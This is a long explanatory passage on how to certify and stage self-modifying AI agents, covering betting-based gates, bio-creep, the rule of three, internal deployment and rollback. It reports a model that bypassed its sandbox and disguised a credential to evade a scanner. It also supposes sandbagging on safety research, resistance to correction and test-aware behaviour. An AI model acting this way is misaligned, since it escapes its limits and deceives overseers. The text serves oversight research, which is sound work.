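An obvious way to save computing is to look at the results as they come in and stop once they are clear. With an ordinary test this is a mistake. Each look is another chance for a lucky streak to cross the line, so the true error rate climbs above the stated one. Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often someone looks, and ZayxShawn's PACE uses one based on betting:

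1. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money for each candidate.
2. It runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail.
3. On each remaining problem it stakes half its money on the candidate. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it.
4. It adopts the candidate if the money ever reaches 20 units, and rejects it if the problems run out first.

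If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the money does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most one in 20. Because this bound holds at every moment, the gate can stop the test at any time. Eight straight wins are enough to adopt a candidate.

ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the agent's prompt so that removing it would be a large, real improvement. In every run, PACE adopted that change and no others. A rule that kept any change with a higher score adopted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false, and used more evaluations than PACE. When the planted instruction did less damage, PACE recovered 14 of the 18 points available. The experiments covered models with at most three billion parameters and only three to five runs per setting.

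PACE limits the error rate for each candidate, not for the whole run, so 40 useless candidates could still lead to two false adoptions on average. It also reuses the same 40 problems in every round, so later proposals can adapt to them, which its guarantee does not cover. A gate can combine the betting test with a shared error budget by raising the required balance at each attempt, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiment with the curves. At the tenth attempt, a candidate must reach 2,200 units, which takes 19 straight wins at PACE's stakes.

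*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system that builds on Wu and colleagues' gate. A self-improving agent affects the data its developers use to judge it, for instance when a new version attracts different tasks. SEA's gate therefore calculates a lower bound on the gain from a change and subtracts an allowance for the shift in the data that the change causes. If the evidence is too weak, SEA returns "no solution found" and keeps the current version.

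Each statistical component of SEA has a proof, but Sengupta leaves open whether the combination is safe when the agent generates its own proposals and data. The allowance also requires an estimate of how strongly a change shifts the data. Sengupta left this gate out of the live programming runs because it was too slow, so the reported gains on real software bugs are not evidence that the gate works.

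### Repairs that damage something else

An overall score can hide the fact that a change improves one kind of task and worsens another. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar et al., 2026) studies how often this happens. Its agent responds to failures by writing itself rules in plain language, while the model's weights stay fixed. A gate outside the agent tests each new rule by replaying up to three recorded failures and up to two sessions where the agent had done something well (protected cases) with the rule in force. To pass, a rule must improve its target measure by at least 0.05 on one of the failures, and no measure may fall by 0.05 or more on any replayed session.

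Across 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. The gate rejected 383 rules because of their replay results. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that had prompted them but damaged behaviour that had worked before, so a gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its target failure would have adopted them.

The figure could be too high or too low. Agents behave differently from run to run, so some of the damage may have been noise, and Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat the replays to check. Two protected cases will also miss a lot of damage. Where replay was impossible, the gate used no protected cases and only checked whether the failure became rarer in the next three sessions. Replay was never possible on the benchmark of command-line tasks, and the gate rejected nothing there.

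Agents with the gate scored higher than agents without self-written rules in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not run agents that adopt every rule untested, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the gate.

They also found that rules could do harm together even though each had passed the gate. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last. The agent began 0.017 ahead of its counterpart without rules and ended 0.016 behind. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the growing amount of text may have distracted the model. The total loss of 0.033 over 57 additional rules is less than 0.001 per rule, far too little for a gate with a margin of 0.05 to detect. A second safeguard, which replayed all recorded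 cases under the full set of rules, used the same margin and also missed the decline.

This was the clearest decline among the five runs with such data (p = 0.022). Across five runs, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck is about 10%. The decline is therefore a plausible example of slow drift, but not a firm measurement of it.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, calculate how much a repair must gain to outweigh the damage it might do. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a change shifts its expected score on the others by at most 0.02 on average. In the worst case the whole shift is a loss, which lowers the overall score by 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The change is certain to help only if repairs to the failed tasks raise the overall score by more than 0.016, which means fixing more than 8% of those tasks.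 Their gate estimates both the gain and the shift, and adds margins for error.

A good agent has few failures left to fix, so this gate eventually hits a ceiling. If the agent already succeeds on 95% of tasks, the allowed shift is again 0.02, and the margins for error add up to 0.04, the ceiling is about 94%, and the gate can no longer approve any change, even a real improvement. Cai and colleagues show that a gate can get past this ceiling by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst case, but it can need more and more tests as the gains get smaller.

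### Bio-creep and slow drift

Medical statisticians encountered the problem of small accumulating losses long before self-improving agents existed. A drug trial often has to show only that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared with the most recently approved one, every drug in the series can be slightly worse than the last, and the final one may be much worse than the first. Statisticians call this "bio-creep".

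*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies the idea to medical software that its manufacturer keeps updating. In the paper, an update is acceptable if no measure of accuracy falls by more than a set margin and at least one rises. One example is a program that detected 87% of blocked arteries in brain scans when regulators approved it. With a margin of one percentage point, ten updates could each lower this detection rate by nearly a point while slightly reducing false alarms. The program would then detect only about 77% of blockages, although every update had met the standard.

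Comparing each update with the original program prevents such a fall, but an update can then pass even if it erases all the gains made since. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that gave no guarantee over the whole series of updates. Policies that limited bad approvals across the series controlled it and still approved most of the beneficial updates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this work as the main forerunner of their gate.

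SEA's gate is vulnerable to the same problem, because it adopts a change if the lower limit for the gain is no worse than a small negative tolerance. The Statistical Gödel Machine requires a strict gain, which prevents drift in the score it measures. But a developer cannot require every change to improve every safety property. An agent that already refuses nearly all dangerous commands has little room to improve, so tests of such properties need a margin.

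A gate can still catch slow drift by also comparing each new version with the original. In the earlier example, 80 changes each reduced an agent's reliability by 0.5%, for a total loss of about a third. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, with the settings for a first attempt, detecting a single loss of 0.005 takes more than 800,000 paired tests, while detecting the accumulated loss of 0.33 takes fewer than 200. The extra comparison needs few tests, but it works only if the gate measures the property that is drifting.

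Changes in the environment are harder to handle. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that procedures like Feng and colleagues' control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same throughout. But hospitals get new patients and scanners, and an agent's users bring new tasks. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) calls for continual validation of changes the agent has already adopted, because both the tasks and the evaluator may drift.

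### The capacity limit

The gate described so far evaluates finished candidates. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask whether an agent that redesigns itself can still learn reliably from limited data. Under the standard learning-theory definition they use, a family of models is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough for the learner to come that close to the best model in the family with that confidence. The same number must work for every possible distribution of data.

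Whether this is possible depends on the family's capacity, which Wang and colleagues measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. For example, a cut-off on a line can separate low values from high ones, but it cannot mark the middle of three points as different from both ends, as a curve with more bends can. If the family can reproduce any labels on 1,000 examples, including random ones, a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that a model will label the next one correctly.

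A self-modifying agent can enlarge the family of models it chooses from. For example, an agent that separates two classes with a polynomial might add another bend whenever this improves its fit. Each change seems like an improvement, but the agent can eventually fit any data. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps the learning guarantee if and only if the whole collection of models it could reach through its own changes has bounded capacity. Finite capacity in each version isn't enough, because capacity can keep growing without limit from one version to the next.

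One proposed gate accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The change must lower the error on a validation set by more than a chosen amount τ plus an allowance for sampling noise, and the new model must belong to a collection whose capacity the developer capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, which also limits how many changes the gate can accept. For example, if the error starts at 30%, the best reachable model has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the limit is 20 changes.

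The cap lets the gate reuse the same validation set, because the noise margin covers every model in the collection at once, including those the agent picks after seeing earlier results. Wu and colleagues' gate needs no cap because it draws new evidence for each frozen candidate. A developer can therefore limit what the agent may become and reuse test data, or avoid that limit by collecting new data for each candidate.

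The theorem concerns the worst possible distribution of data, so it is less alarming for real agents. Large neural networks often learn well in practice even though they have enough capacity to memorise their training examples. Any agent on a real computer also has bounded capacity, because its storage is finite. But for a one-gigabyte model the bound is about eight billion, and the guarantee would require billions of examples. No one has yet found a way to cap a language-model agent's capacity tightly enough to be useful without crippling the agent.

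### What a certificate covers

A certificate supports only the claim that the new version averages higher on the declared score over the declared distribution of tasks, subject to the stated chance of error. In the image experiment, that distribution was a fixed pool of 49,968 images. The certificate did not cover new photographs, even of the same kinds of objects, so Wu and colleagues checked a separate set at the end.

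An average can hide rare disasters, as can the expected utility of the original Gödel machine. Suppose a new version of a programming agent completes three percentage points more tasks than the old one, but deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 tasks. In 50,900 tests the deletion would probably happen about five times, but if each one counts only as a failed task, the new version would still pass the gate. A separate rule that rejects any version that deletes a database during testing would help, but such rules only catch disasters that somebody listed and that are common enough to occur in the tests.

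A good score now also doesn't show that the agent will respond to correction later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually gives less weight to the corrections. It would keep passing tests of its current behaviour while people lost the ability to change that behaviour. They suggest giving the agent a batch of corrections and measuring how much it changes, which would allow a gate to test for responsiveness to correction.

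Each such addition extends the certificate to one more declared property. The score still omits anything nobody has thought to measure, and the test tasks don't cover situations that arise only when customers use the agent.

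## Staged deployment and what a clean record shows

Staged deployment exposes a new version to such situations a few at a time. For a programming agent, there might be four stages:

1. Isolated tests. The agent works in a sandbox on tasks that testers have chosen. The company can run thousands of these tests, which reveal broken tools and any other fault that somebody thought to test for.
2. Running alongside people without acting. The agent receives real requests and proposes what it would do, but people do the work. The company learns how the agent handles real requests before it can damage anything.
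3. Limited internal use. The company's own staff give the agent real work, with real access to files and programs, and watch it closely. This can reveal faults that appear only when the agent has to build on the results of its own earlier actions.
4. Wider use. Customers bring unusual requests, and some try to misuse the agent. There are now so many runs that very rare failures start to appear.

Running an agent alongside people reveals less than doing the same with a system that makes one decision at a time. Once a person departs from the agent's proposal, the rest of the task follows from the person's choice, and nobody sees where the agent's choice would have led. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, the comparison tests little beyond the first few. Self-driving cars pose a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical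 Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that if a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

Internal use can reveal behaviour that isolated tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but during limited internal use this one often kept looking for a way around them. It once bypassed the sandbox to publish a result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour.

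OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

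This is good evidence that internal use finds faults that tests miss. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because the replayed situations came from the same incidents that guided the repair. The limit on exposure also partly failed. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published result, but other people had already used it in their own work.

### Limiting exposure and gathering evidence

A small deployment stage limits the damage an undiscovered fault can do. It is also meant to provide evidence that justifies the next stage, but it is much less effective at that.

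Suppose an online shop handles 100,000 orders a day and lets a new version of its agent process 1% of them. If the new version corrupts one order in 100 and the staff take three days to notice, the shop has 30 corrupted orders instead of 3,000. This limit holds however little the shop knows about the agent, as long as the damage stays within the exposed orders and somebody notices it. The benefit of a small stage therefore depends on least privilege, because giving the agent only 1% of the orders does not limit the loss if it can delete the database that all orders share.

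Now suppose that the three days pass without a corrupted order, so the shop has a record of 3,000 clean orders. A version that corrupts one order in 1,000 would still produce such a record about 5% of the time, and at full use it would corrupt 100 orders a day. A smaller stage would limit the loss from a bad version but make rare failures harder to detect.

### The rule of three

We can calculate how much evidence of safety a clean record provides. Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one run, and suppose it has completed n independent runs without failing.

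1. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n.
2. The larger p is, the less likely such a record becomes. Its chance falls to 5% when (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below this bound, or even zero.

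After 100 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. If the company then allows 1,000 runs, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 30 failures on average. Another method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it on the record. The expected failure rate after n clean runs is then 1/(n + 2). For 100 runs this is 1/102, or about 10 failures in the next 1,000. The chance that all 1,000 will be clean is 101/1,101, or about 9%.

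The size of the next stage matters as much as the length of the record. If the next stage has k times as many runs as the record so far, the bound allows 3k failures, whether the record is 100 runs or 100 million. A stage with ten times as many runs as the record always allows 30 failures. Keeping the number at three limits each new stage to as many runs as all the earlier stages combined. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a similar result for software that runs continuously. If the software has run for t hours without failing and an observer has no other information, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 50%.

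The rule assumes the runs are independent. If ten customers each send 100 nearly identical requests, the company has 1,000 clean runs but may have learned little more than it would from ten. The bound would then be closer to 30% than to 0.3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

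Salako and Muhammad give an example in which more clean runs can reduce confidence. They calculate the lowest confidence in a classifier that is consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, including some doubt that the runs are independent. This confidence rises at first as clean runs accumulate, but later falls towards zero. Easy conditions throughout could also produce a very long clean record, so the record eventually becomes stronger evidence of easy conditions than of a low failure rate.

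The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If monitoring detects only a fraction d of them, a clean record limits the rate of detected failures, p × d, so the bound on p becomes 3/(nd). If monitoring catches one failure in ten, 1,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, instead of up to 0.3%.

### Very rare failures

For some failures, even 0.3% would be far too high. US regulators require catastrophic failures in civil aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior information would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure to conclude that it had a 50% chance of another billion hours without failure. A strong prior belief in the system's safety can reduce the required testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief,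 not the testing.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, engineers would need about 10 billion hours of testing. That is more than a million years for one copy of the system and 114 years for 10,000 copies.

Finding and fixing bugs during the test does not avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, fixing a handful of bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. But the remaining bugs were rarer and so took longer to find. If that trend had continued, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

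A company that runs an AI agent is in a better position than an aircraft manufacturer because it can run many copies at once and may need a less extreme level of reliability. If a million independent tasks all go well in one day, the company can show that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A million copies could complete 10 billion hours of testing in about 14 months, but the company would have to keep the same version throughout, and a self-improving agent may change every day.

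In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) set the more modest goal of working out how far a clean record justifies the next period of operation. They call the answer the confidence horizon. The assessor states only P, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. If there is a fault, the calculation assumes the least favourable failure rate.

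Suppose that the system has completed T runs and the company wants to allow kT more. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T runs. The chance that the next kT runs will also be clean is then at least the smallest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of

[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

With P = 92% and k = 5, the minimum is about 95%, at x of about 0.7. The most worrying fault is therefore rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in a period five times as long. A company that wants 95% confidence can allow a next period five times as long as the record, though the clean record raised its confidence only from 92% to 95%. If the next period is only as long as the record, an initial confidence of 82% is enough to reach 95%.

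The horizon is shorter in calendar time if use is growing. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a manufacturer adds vehicles to a fleet at a constant rate, one clean year justifies about 1.45 more years instead of five. Use of a popular AI agent may grow exponentially. If its total use doubles every month, it grows sixfold in about 2.6 months, so the horizon stays at about 2.6 months however long the clean record gets.

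The main obstacle to using this method for AI agents is that nobody can currently justify a 92% probability that an agent based on a language model has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think such a figure is plausible for simple safety systems in controlled places, such as a driverless truck in a mine, but not for cars on public roads. Even thorough assessments can be wrong, and *How to reason about Risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. The method is better suited to the protected part of the system, such as the code that checks permissions, because that part can be simple and does not change with each version.

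### Old evidence about a new version

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Each time a self-improving agent adopts a change, it becomes a new system, and strictly speaking its clean record starts again from zero. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system used in identical conditions.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. They propose that the developer justify the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one and state how likely the claim is. The more likely it is, the more the old record counts. One of their best examples is adding an independent monitor that can only stop the system in an emergency. The new version can fail only in situations where the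 old one would also have failed, so the old record remains relevant.

This argument is weaker for an agent, because an agent can react when something stops it. In OpenAI's account, the model looked for another route after the scanner blocked it. It would have had no reason to take that route without the scanner, so adding a safeguard can lead to behaviour that is missing from the old record.

The doubts also add up over many changes. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that each change is harmless, and suppose these judgements are independent. After 80 changes, the number of rounds in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, the chance that all of them were harmless is 0.99^80, or about 45%. Littlewood and Strigini consider whether a series of small improvements, each with a long clean record, could make a system extremely reliable. They find this convincing only if the interactions between the system's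 parts are simple and well understood. They note that some large programs reach a stage where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do.

Old evidence therefore counts only if the developer can show that a change has little effect on the behaviour the evidence covers. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to this. If an agent has no permission to delete customer data, the evidence about deletion still holds after a complete rewrite of its text editor. But a one-line change to how the agent responds to a refused request could invalidate its whole record of respecting limits. When the developer retrains the model, nobody can yet show which of its behaviours have stayed the same.

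A similar problem arises when an agent fails and is then repaired. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an argument by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start again. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, and the agent fails on its 100th run. If the company starts again, it needs 1,000 clean runs. If it keeps the old record, it needs about 1,480 more clean runs, because the 95% bound with one failure in n runs is about 4.7/n. Keeping the record is still not cautious enough if the repair made the agent worse.

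A new version can also have a fault that the old one lacked. Suppose a company's research model has a long clean record, but its retrained successor does worse work on safety research than on other tasks, without disclosing this. The old record would then be misleading about the successor. The company could not have ruled out the fault by checking whether a particular part of the training had changed, unless it knew what had caused the fault.

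If the company's monitors also missed the poor work, a record without alarms would be weak evidence even about the successor. If the company then used the successor to test or improve the next model, hidden underperformance could also weaken the evidence for the next stage.

### Sudden gains in capability

One objection to staged deployment is that a new version may be able to do harmful things that the old one could not. The old version's clean record then reflects its lack of ability, and the company may widen deployment just as this protection disappears.

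A company can respond by putting every new version through all the stages again and testing both its abilities and its behaviour before each stage. If a test shows that a model can now find flaws in a sandbox, the company can strengthen the sandbox before anyone uses the model. This is a good response as long as the company tests for the right ability and has time to complete the stages.

Fixed waiting periods may not be enough if AI research speeds up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a company can put an improved AI system to work on further research almost immediately. They cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that Claude leads, which was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. They also estimate, from limited data, that if AI research became fully automated and no other bottleneck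 emerged, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that pace, a four-week trial would cover as much progress as 40 weeks does today.

### Different behaviour in testing and in use

A clean record can also mislead when the agent's abilities stay the same. The rule of three covers only runs of the same kind as those in the record, and an agent may behave differently in use than in tests. This can happen without any deception. OpenAI's tests were designed for shorter tasks, and its model's persistence became a problem only when the model worked for much longer. A capable agent that works against its limits might also recognise a test and behave well until it has more freedom.

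Developers can make the tests more realistic, for example by replaying real sessions, as OpenAI did. They can also rely more on internal use, in which the agent does real work. Both measures help against innocent differences between testing and deployment, and make it harder for an agent to tell when it is being tested. However, an agent may still infer the stage of deployment from the small group of users and close monitoring.

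Neither measure helps if the harmful behaviour depends on an opportunity that exists only in wider use. Suppose an agent would misuse access to a customer's bank account, but nobody gives it that access during the internal stage. The company would learn nothing about this behaviour from even 100 million clean runs. The best remaining reply is that a wider stage can start with few customers, tight permissions and active monitoring, so that the first failure does limited damage. A company that relies on this reply still benefits from limited exposure, but it can no longer claim that the earlier record justified the wider stage.

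### Internal use without safeguards

For an agent that helps to build AI systems, internal use may be the most dangerous stage of deployment, although companies often regard it as a cautious early stage because it involves few people. Inside the company, the agent may have access to training code, large amounts of computing power and the next model, which ordinary customers cannot give it.

Internal deployment may also be the last stage. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Their reasons included keeping an advantage over competitors and saving scarce computing power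 for research. Others expected the need for revenue to push companies towards public release. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the numbers do not represent the whole field.

Companies sometimes have weaker safeguards on the AI models they use internally than on the ones they release. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that Alan Chan, the lead author of the paper on an intelligence explosion, warned that models used internally may not have gone through much safety testing. OpenAI acknowledged intentionally leaving safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

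A developer can have good reason to switch off a safeguard in a test. For example, it will learn little about how well a model can attack computer systems if a filter blocks every attempt. But both sets of incidents began in tests that were supposed to be isolated, so a company cannot treat isolated testing as free of risk. Results from a test without safeguards are also weak evidence of how the same model behaves with them, and vice versa. Chan and colleagues add that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report, so outsiders may not know that this stage has begun.

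### Thresholds, change plans and limits on pace

Some AI companies base safeguards on what a model can do instead of on its record. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" threshold, which required stronger security, if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" threshold was fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. If a model reached the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly distinguished a model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher from one that could dramatically accelerate progress.

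Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose two thresholds for the whole industry, with safeguards that should be ready before a company reaches each one:

| Threshold | Definition | Safeguards due beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Agents automate most internal research | Doing without agents would cost the company more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Staff understand the safety-critical details of training and testing, and can detect serious misuse of computing power by agents |
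| Agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | They could do so within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run | The company promptly tells its government about catastrophic risks and can prevent the theft or escape of its AI software |

Thresholds of this kind address sudden gains in capability better than a clean record does, because they require safeguards to be in place before the dangerous ability appears. However, they are difficult to measure, since no company will lay off half its researchers to find out whether it has crossed the first threshold. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as a way of communicating, not as triggers for action, and add that most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare.

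Medical device regulation has a more precise way to decide which changes need a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it asks the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

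Such a plan defines in advance what counts as a small change. A company could write one that lets a self-improving agent revise its prompts and tools after specified tests, but requires any new permission or retrained model to start again at the first stage. This would work well for routine changes but exclude many of the most valuable ones, because an agent that searches for new ideas will find improvements nobody listed. A medical device also has a fixed purpose, such as detecting blocked arteries, so it is much easier to tell whether an update has made it worse.

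Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. This would be one possible condition for continuing to develop or deploy AI systems, alongside requirements such as better monitoring. Such a limit would strengthen staged deployment because successive versions would differ less, making evidence about one more relevant to the next, and each stage could last long enough to produce a useful record.

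It is hard to define what the limit should apply to. A limit on benchmark scores would miss abilities the benchmark does not cover, and a measure of capability might miss a change in behaviour, such as a new tendency to get around safeguards. A developer also may not know how capable a model is until it has trained it. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that slower progress would delay the benefits of AI. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether regulatory "red lines" were a good idea, though almost all favoured more transparency.

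Transparency would be easier to achieve than limits, and any limit would depend on it. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they decide to expand internal use of AI research systems, how they oversee those systems and what incidents occur. Regulators would need this information before a model is released publicly, because by then it may already have helped build its successor.

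## Reversibility and the effects that rollback cannot undo

Even if a company releases a new version carefully, some faults will reach real work, and the company will have to undo them. It can return to an earlier version, which is called rollback, but how much this repairs depends on where the damage is.

Suppose an online shop's agent rewrites its own refund procedure. The new version pays some customers twice and emails them other people's addresses. The shop can restore the old procedure in a minute, because an agent's state (its code, prompts, memory and weights) is data, and the shop kept a copy. Correcting the order database takes longer, since staff have kept using it, and the shop can't undo the disclosure of the addresses.

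*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what an agent knows, which developers can always roll back, and its changes to the outside world, which they can only partly reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that undo outside effects, such as payments, are even rarer.

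### Classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And nobody outside must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The emailed addresses fail the last requirement, however good the shop's backups are.

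Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Viewing pending code changes | Act freely |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Saving changes to a project's history | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
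| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without approval |

They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. Even 31 may be too high. Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31, with an AI system suggesting most of the ratings, and rated only two tools in the sample restorable. A review by one co-author doesn't measure the labels' accuracy, but it shows how much a label depends on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed the change.

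The same action can also be reversible in one setting and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in an editor with formatting. A rule based only on the tool's name would treat all these cases alike.

### Restoring the agent and its data

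A versioned archive, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps old versions of the agent so that developers can restart one. The archive has to include everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. If it contains the code but not the file where the agent records its lessons, the old version will start with the new version's lessons.

A snapshot copies a whole system at one moment, including its files and sometimes its running programs. To roll back an agent, developers have to restore its environment and its working text together. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting an agent's information does not repair the files the agent has altered. If developers restore only the files, the agent's notes may describe work that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that returns the environment and the working text to the same checkpoint and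 gives the agent a memory of its earlier attempts, so it can avoid repeating mistakes. In a self-improving agent, that memory also allows a faulty version to influence the restored one, so developers should inspect the memory before keeping it.

A transaction groups several changes so that a database makes either all of them or none. The program can cancel the changes until it commits the transaction. A task that lasts hours and involves several outside services rarely fits into one transaction, so engineers use a method from 1987 called a saga, which pairs each step with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and then fails to find a hotel, the compensating action cancels the flight.

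*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply these ideas to agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS divides its work into small transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent lists the actions taken, and the system keeps or reverses a transaction based on a measure of severity.

An undo command may also arrive too late. One database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed every change before it reported back, so a later command to cancel had no effect. They could still restore the old values, but only because they had saved them beforehand.

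Delayed execution holds an action for a set time before it takes effect, as some email programs do with outgoing messages. Unlike a backup, a delay also helps with irreversible actions, because people can cancel them during the wait. Delays slow the work, especially if the agent needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

### Harm before recovery

A simple model shows how much harm an agent can do before anyone restores the system. Let r be the number of actions per hour, q the share that are harmful, and T the number of hours it takes to detect the fault and restore the system. The expected number of harmful actions is then

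H = r × q × T

If an agent takes 600 actions an hour, one in 200 is harmful, and recovery comes after nine hours, then the number of harmful actions before recovery, H, is 600 × 1/200 × 9 = 27. If a tenth of those are irreversible, the effects of about three will remain even after a perfect rollback.

The model counts harmful actions without weighting them by severity, so a confusing email counts the same as the publication of every customer's address. It also assumes that the agent keeps working until recovery is complete. If detection takes eight of the nine hours and restoration takes one, a company that pauses the agent as soon as it detects the fault reduces the number of harmful actions only from 27 to 24, because most of them happen before anybody notices.

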